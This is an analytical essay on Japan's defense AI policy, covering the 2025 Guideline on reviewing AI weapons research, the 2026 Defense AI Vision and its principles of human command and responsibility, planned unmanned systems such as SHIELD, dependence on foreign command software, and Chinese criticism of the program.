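Defense Minister Gen Nakatani said the Guideline was meant to help the Ministry of Defense manage risk in its research and to make the rules predictable for businesses that want to take part (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). He expected this predictability to promote the use of AI in equipment.

The Guideline stops some weapons but also helps the ministry obtain others, because it shows companies considering a contract which projects the ministry will refuse and what evidence it will demand for the rest. Companies can then plan their records and tests from the start. In an appendix, the ministry suggested tools from a US Defense Department collection. Most of them are standard and open source, which could make compliance cheaper.

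Sharma (2024) wrote in *Japan's AI defence policy* that Japan's major industrial companies still hesitated to link their names with military AI. A published ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons may reassure them, but Sharma wrote before the Guideline existed, and neither he nor the ministry offered evidence of such an effect.

Reviewers also need to know how a company trained its AI, but that information may be a trade secret. The Japan Times reported that the Guideline's effectiveness depends partly on how much of this information companies disclose.

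### What the checks leave open

Reviews designed for Japanese research projects do not cover drones that Japan buys ready-made. In the 2024 Basic Policy, the ministry partly addressed this gap by promising not to introduce any equipment that the law forbids it to use, and to confirm legality when introducing AI equipment as well as when developing it. For responsible use in operations, it promised only to keep studying measures covering a system's whole life.

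In 2019, Japan and the other CCW members also endorsed guiding principles on LAWS, agreeing to determine whether new weapons are lawful when they buy or adopt them as well as when they develop them (有本, 2025, *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*). This principle corresponds to A-1. Neither ministry document contains such a counterpart to A-2 for purchases, so the test for weapons without human involvement is weakest when Japan buys weapons from abroad.

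The Guideline affects operations indirectly. Its last technical review comes before units start using a system, and the ministry recommends trials with those units before they take over responsibility for the system's risks. But an officer can use a well-designed system badly, and the Guideline does not set rules for individual attacks.

The Japan Times called objectivity and reliability a key challenge because ministry officials screen the ministry's own research. The ministry separates the reviewers from the office that runs the project, includes legal experts and can consult outside specialists on AI, but it does not have to consult those specialists or get their agreement. The initial risk classification may matter most, because a project classed as low risk avoids both reviews. The Guideline does not specify who decides the classification.

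The ministry also did not promise to publish the results of the reviews. In an August 2025 evaluation, two months after the Guideline, it proposed a ¥2.5 billion project on small attack drones. One person would operate several drones, which would coordinate their attacks autonomously and pick out targets. Such AI would clearly affect a destructive function, yet the evaluation mentions neither the Guideline nor a risk class. It records only that outside experts did not dispute the need for the project. Readers therefore cannot tell from the evaluation how much control the operator would have. The omission does not prove that the ministry skipped the review, because work on the prototype was not due to start until fiscal 2026.

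Arimoto Mayu (有本), a lawyer, distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each action ("in the loop"), systems that act by themselves while a person watches and can stop them ("on the loop"), and systems that act with no human involvement ("out of the loop"). A-2 clearly excludes the last type. The ministry did not choose between the other two, and in Requirement B it asks only for operator control at an "appropriate" time and to an "appropriate" degree.

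One argument for this flexibility is that a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to react, while an officer planning a strike may have hours, so a single rule would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But the ministry could have set a minimum for each type of weapon, such as the time an operator must have to refuse an attack. Without such minimums, reviewers who work for the organization that wants the weapon must decide case by case.

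### Caution, culture and bureaucracy

*Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), an RSIS paper by Tomida Haruka, described Japan's progress as "cautious but steady". Tomida noted that the United States, Britain and France had published defense AI policies several years earlier, but saw the Basic Policy as a logical step after years of Japanese research. She considered excessive reluctance to use AI a strategic disadvantage and expected guidelines to lower the barriers for companies. Although she wrote in her own name, Tomida is a Defense Ministry official, so her approval is not an independent assessment. She also described the policy as a "human-in-the-loop" approach, which is stricter than the ministry's own wording.

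Sharma, a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation in India, traced Japan's slow adoption of military AI to the aftermath of the Second World War, when civilian researchers decided not to work with the military. He argued that success would depend on how fast the forces could adopt civilian technology and whether officials could manage the rules for security and ethics.

Outside experts put more pressure on Japan's Ministry of Defense at a public spending review on 20 June 2025, two weeks after the Guideline appeared. According to the ministry's published minutes, one urged it to act with a strong sense of crisis because armed forces in Ukraine and Israel were already gaining experience with AI. Another warned that future domestic AI rules could accidentally restrict defense. Several doubted that ¥120 million for advice and training could both raise general skills and produce specialists.

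The ministry's spending on AI projects was far larger, but it had fallen from ¥90.6 billion in fiscal 2023 to ¥54.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Large contracts can distort such figures from year to year, so the drop alone does not show that adoption was slowing. The experts' more basic complaint was that the ministry was counting projects and pieces of advice without showing what AI had improved. The official in charge replied that the ministry was still finding suitable measures by trial and error. It could count the hours AI saved in drafting answers for parliament, he said, but had no good way to measure how much AI improved the way the SDF would fight.

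## The 2026 Defense AI Vision and the plan for mass unmanned forces

On 27 November 2026 the Ministry of Defense published the Defense AI Vision, a revision of the 2024 Basic Policy. In 2024 the ministry had asked whether AI could help with problems people had already identified. It now wants to go beyond separate uses of AI and change how Japan exercises its defense power. The journalist Kojima Hiroaki (小島寛明), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (2026), called the earlier policy somewhat restrained and the new one a more active commitment.

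The ministry put no budgets or deadlines in the Vision. The purchases are in the ministry's annual budgets and in the revision of the three security documents, which the government planned to complete by the end of 2026. In late November the government was still negotiating the five-year total, so the larger figures below come from a draft.

### Three transitions

The ministry attributed the revision partly to changes in AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). The ministry pointed to AI agents, which connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within set limits of authority, and to "physical AI", which helps robots perceive and act. It also argued that Japan must get more from limited staff, time and money as its population shrinks.

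The ministry organized its aims as three transitions:

- turning information quickly into decisions and action
- having people command and bear responsibility
- choosing AI for itself and continually improving it

The first transition would link tasks that the ministry had listed separately in 2024. If an unknown ship approached a remote island, for example, software might match its radar track with a satellite image, list the commander's options and estimate the fuel each option would need. The ministry wants no break between receiving information, making a decision, moving units and supplying them.

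The 2026 Defense AI Vision again named seven fields of work, but finding and identifying targets, the first field in 2024, no longer has its own heading. The ministry now treats radar tracks and satellite images as part of information analysis. It also added a field for training and international missions. In cybersecurity, the ministry wants to protect AI systems as well as use them, since an attacker could tamper with their training data or plant misleading information for them to read.

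Some of the groundwork is still missing. The ministry's first priority is an inventory of its data, although it had already planned a data catalogue in 2024. It also wants to stop staff from avoiding AI because they are unsure whether they may use it. One official will oversee AI, data and digital systems.

The ministry will judge success by the quality and speed of decisions, the safety of personnel and total cost, rather than by how many AI systems it installs. This partly addresses a complaint from outside experts in 2025 that the ministry was counting projects without showing results. But the ministry left the targets to a later implementation plan.

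### Five principles and the restated refusal

The ministry set five principles for using AI:

1. People hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and follows laws and rules.
3. Systems are safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. Japan can keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Units start from the mission, then introduce and improve AI quickly.

The third principle extends checks into operations, which the 2025 Guideline barely covered. The ministry accepted that an AI system's performance can change after delivery, so it called for monitoring during use, regular reassessment, checks after each update and a way to return to an earlier version. It also wanted to be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, as far as is technically possible and reasonable.

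Under the second principle, the ministry restated Japan's declared position that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It added no new limit. Like Japan's UN papers, the statement covers developing such weapons but does not mention buying them abroad. The ministry also promised to apply the relevant rules, presumably including the 2025 Guideline, to equipment that uses AI.

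### What "ultimate command and responsibility" means

The ministry changed its wording on the human role more than its wording on autonomous weapons.

| Point | 2024 Basic Policy | 2026 Defense AI Vision |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Supports human judgment | Supports human judgment; people make the decisions themselves |
| Main commitment | "human involvement must be ensured" | "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" |
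| What people do | Not specified in detail | Set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it and intervene when necessary |
| Excessive trust in AI | No specific duty in the general rule on human involvement | Training for users and supervisors, who must check AI proposals against other information |

Kyodo News judged in *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the ministry had strengthened its language on human oversight. There is a good case for this reading, since "involvement" could mean as little as pressing a button, whereas command implies authority over the whole operation. The ministry also now requires systems that people can supervise and stop, which gives engineers a definite design goal.

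Checking every output can also be weak control, because an officer who receives hundreds of recommendations an hour, nearly all of them correct, may start approving them without thinking. Researchers call this automation bias, and the ministry named it as a danger. An officer could exercise more judgment by deciding beforehand which area an AI system may search and what it may do there than by approving each result in two seconds.

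In the second transition, the ministry wants to move away from operations in which people only check AI outputs. People would set the purpose and limits, supervise according to the use and the risk, and be able to intervene when necessary. The word "only" is ambiguous here. The ministry could mean that people will keep checking outputs and take on these further duties or, less reassuringly, that AI will act within its limits without a check on each step.

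An officer could be fully responsible for a drone's attack without having looked at its target, just as a commander is already responsible for acts of subordinates that he or she never sees. The 2024 wording was vague, but "involvement" at least suggested that a person takes part. The new wording makes it clearer who is responsible for an attack but leaves open whether anyone decides on that particular attack.

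A supervisor can intervene only if they notice the mistake, have time to act and still have a working link to the machine. The ministry said it would examine other ways to continue missions when communications fail or AI is unavailable. Supply staff could go back to using the telephone, while an armed drone could return to base or continue alone, with no supervisor able to intervene.

The ministry was stricter about headquarters work, writing that it was not seeking command and control in which AI makes the judgments. It said AI should sort information, narrow the options and, where possible, show commanders the assumptions behind a proposal and how certain it is. People would make the final assessment of an opponent's intentions. The looser reading is therefore more plausible for unmanned weapons than for headquarters work.

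On balance, the Vision strengthens the duty to design and supervise AI systems but does not guarantee that a human will decide on each attack. 日本時事新聞 considered the ministry's general approach reasonable for a country with fewer personnel, but noted that the implementation plan would have to show at which points in each mission humans supervise and intervene.

### The Iran war and the speed of American decisions

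Pressure for faster decisions had grown during 2026. In April, *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (Defense Science and Technology Board, 2026), a report by a ministry advisory body, urged more use of AI to support commanders and operate unmanned assets. The board argued that the three services could no longer fight largely separately and needed to combine information from every domain at once. Its report is not official policy, but the ministry later adopted much the same aim.

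On 4 September the ministry presented its analysis of the US-Israeli war with Iran. It concluded that a new way of fighting, which combines many drones with AI, had become established, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The analysis covered American use of AI to select targets and the means of attacking them. The ministry said that the SDF must not fall behind the US military in decision-making speed, and planned to reflect this conclusion in the revised security documents.

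The ministry measured the SDF against the forces of Japan's ally, the United States, and the two would probably fight side by side in a war near Japan. If American officers could choose targets much faster than Japanese officers could assess them, Japan might have little influence over joint operations. Faster assessment could help Japan keep its own judgment, provided its officers used the time saved to think about the decision.

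The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV has also used the war to argue against such systems. Its *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026) asserted that an American system Japan planned to introduce had already caused the mistaken bombing of a primary school. It did not name the system or cite an investigation, so the claim is weak evidence that AI caused the strike.

Whatever role AI played there, a faster system does not by itself correct an outdated entry in a target database, and it may leave officers less time to find the error. The ministry has promised to cross-check AI proposals, but this addresses the risk only if commanders accept that some attacks will be slower.

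### From SHIELD to 52,000 unmanned systems

The ministry's first large purchase of this kind is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a layered system of unmanned assets for defending the coast. According to its March 2026 slides, the ministry plans to use ¥100.1 billion from its fiscal 2026 budget to have SHIELD in place during fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

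The trade publication Army Recognition, in *Japan FY2026 Defense Budget Positions SHIELD Drones as Core Pillar*, interpreted SHIELD as a plan to exhaust an attacker's weapons around Japan's southwestern islands, with less emphasis on protecting a few expensive ships and aircraft. The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (31 August 2026), later described a similar idea. During an invasion by sea, unmanned assets would "absorb" enemy attacks and work with long-range missiles to stop the invading force early and far from Japan. Warships that fire interceptors at cheap drones have fewer left to stop the missiles that follow.

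In the same request, the ministry put AI first and unmanned assets second among nine priorities. It wants the SDF to use unmanned assets better than any other organization in the world, and to transform Japan's defenses within five years. It also plans to use unmanned assets for counterstrikes. One research project would put AI on a satellite to combine data from other satellites and exchange information with long-range missiles in flight. This would be a specific use of AI to meet the need for targets that the government identified in 2022.

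The request totals about ¥9 trillion, but many items have no price because they depend on the revised security documents. These are some of the amounts that the ministry did specify, before any additions:

| Item in the fiscal 2027 request | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 MQ-9B long-endurance drones | ¥292.2 billion | Surveillance, especially over the Pacific |
| Small attack drones, three types | ¥36.3 billion | Circling in the air, then quickly destroying people, vehicles and other targets |
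| Drones to collect target information | ¥11.3 billion | Finding targets for other weapons |
| Drone to accompany Japan's next fighter | ¥9.7 billion | Research on a craft that makes decisions autonomously, deceives the enemy and jams its signals |
| Interceptor drones | ¥7.6 billion | Attacking enemy aircraft such as drones |

In the August request, seventeen large surveillance aircraft cost about eight times as much as all the small attack drones with a stated price. The unpriced items could change that ratio, so the request is only weak evidence of the final balance between expensive and expendable machines.

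CCTV reported in September, citing several people involved, that the government was considering about 52,000 unmanned systems in its draft of the next buildup program, which covers fiscal 2027 to 2031. Strengthening AI and unmanned capabilities would cost about ¥7 trillion, according to the report, six times the amount in the current plan.

| Type in the draft | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Long-range drones for attacking land targets | 10,000 |
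| Drones for surveillance and collecting information | 7,500 |
| Anti-ship drones | 1,300 |
| Ground vehicles for combat support and guarding bases | 1,200 |
| Underwater vehicles for tasks such as laying mines and firing long-range missiles | 200 |
| Surface vessels for rescue and launching missiles | More than 30 |

These types total only about 20,000, and the report did not describe the other 32,000 or so systems. Many may be small and cheap. Even if the whole ¥7 trillion were spent on hardware, the average system would cost about ¥135 million, compared with roughly ¥17 billion for each MQ-9B in the August request.

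The funding is also uncertain. In late November Kyodo reported that the government was moving to cut the five-year total from the ministry's estimate of ¥70–80 trillion to just under ¥60 trillion, as 小島寛明 noted. The lower figure would still exceed the current program's ¥43 trillion in nominal terms, but some observers saw it as a cut in real terms because of inflation and the weak yen. If the ¥7 trillion survived intact, its share would rise from about a tenth of the total to nearly an eighth, and the government would have to find larger savings elsewhere.

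Personnel are a further constraint. Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), called a reduction in SDF personnel unavoidable in the medium to long term. In 2022, it had planned only to avoid an increase. The draft would provide about one unmanned system for every three soldiers in the army's planned strength of 149,000. The systems would not all operate at once, and units would lose many in combat. Even so, having this many systems would make it harder to save personnel while supervising each attack.

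The government is also considering research on humanoid robots for guarding bases and moving supplies. The robots would reduce the number of personnel needed for these tasks, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

### Who controls the command system

The most disputed purchase may be software that the ministry proposed in its fiscal 2027 request. It would support decisions at the Joint Operations Command, which directs the army, navy and air force together, by combining data, showing the current situation and helping select targets. To introduce it early, the ministry wants to use existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese alternatives. The ministry did not name a supplier or give a price.

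Three weeks earlier, the newspaper Yomiuri had described a plan to put Japanese AI at the core of the SDF's central command system and add foreign AI to it, according to *日本拟为自卫队引入国产AI* (2026) from the Chinese outlet Kankan News (看看新闻). The two accounts are consistent if the ministry buys a foreign system first and builds a Japanese core later. But organizations often struggle to replace a system once their staff, data and procedures depend on it.

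Daimon Mikishi, a member of parliament for the Japanese Communist Party, warned that the military AI the government planned to buy would not be bound by the exclusively defense-oriented policy. He saw a danger of pre-emptive attack, according to CCTV. The broadcaster also reported concerns in Japan that AI could mistake friends for enemies or civilians for combatants, and that it could be unclear who was responsible for an error.

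The ministry says in the Vision that AI will not command. A person bound by Japanese and international law will give the orders. This addresses the fear that software might start a war by itself well, but it addresses less fully the more likely failure that AI misleads the person giving the order. Japan may not strike first, so a commander must judge whether an attack has begun. If an AI system wrongly identified an exercise as launch preparations, people could order an unlawful strike in good faith.

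The ministry wants commanders to see the information and uncertainty behind AI proposals, which should reduce this danger, but it promised this only as far as possible. A foreign supplier's trade secrets could limit what they see, as could the difficulty of explaining how a large model reached its result. If the system misled a careful officer, a rule that people bear responsibility would put the blame on someone but might not show what caused the error.

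The ministry said that, to limit its dependence on outside products, it must be able to update, stop or replace them by its own decision. It plans to check whether it could move its data to another system when a contract ends, and to keep in Japan the essential skills for evaluating and running AI. It also proposed a secure "sovereign" cloud for secret data and a platform that would choose among several AI models according to a task's difficulty and secrecy.

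The ministry will compare domestic and foreign products on performance, safety and continuity of supply, rather than aim to make everything in Japan. 小島寛明 considered even this hard to achieve because American companies dominate AI, and suspected that the ministry mainly wants to remain free to switch products or stop using them. That freedom is in tension with the ministry's wish for closer interoperability with US forces, because the simplest way to work at American speed is to use American systems, which would make them harder to leave.

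### China's charge of remilitarization

The Chinese government sees the program as part of a wider break with Japan's postwar limits. On 26 November, the day before Japan's defense ministry published the Vision, the Chinese military spokesman Chen Xi accused Japan's leaders of deliberately breaching the country's exclusively defense-oriented policy and speeding up "remilitarization". The Chinese defense ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), records his charge that Japan posed a real threat to peace in the region. His remarks concerned Japan's defense policy in general, not the Vision.

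CCTV carried a more specific argument from Meng Mingming (孟明铭), a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He accepted that Japan has a real recruitment problem, but argued that it was using harmless tasks such as rescue and patrols as cover for testing robots that it could later arm. He also warned that military AI would lower the threshold for conflict and deepen distrust in East Asia.

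The claim about cover is weak because the Japanese ministry openly requests money for drones that attack people and vehicles, so it has little need to use rescue robots to hide its intentions. It also gives China's own activity as a reason for its plans. According to the fiscal 2027 request, Chinese aircraft carriers entered the Pacific five times in 2025, up from twice in 2022, and takeoffs and landings on the carriers there rose from about 320 to 1,460.

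Meng's warning about distrust is harder to dismiss, even though state media published it and China is expanding its own forces. Japan told the UN in 2019 that negotiators might struggle to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Chinese planners would face the same difficulty with 10,000 long-range drones built to attack land targets.
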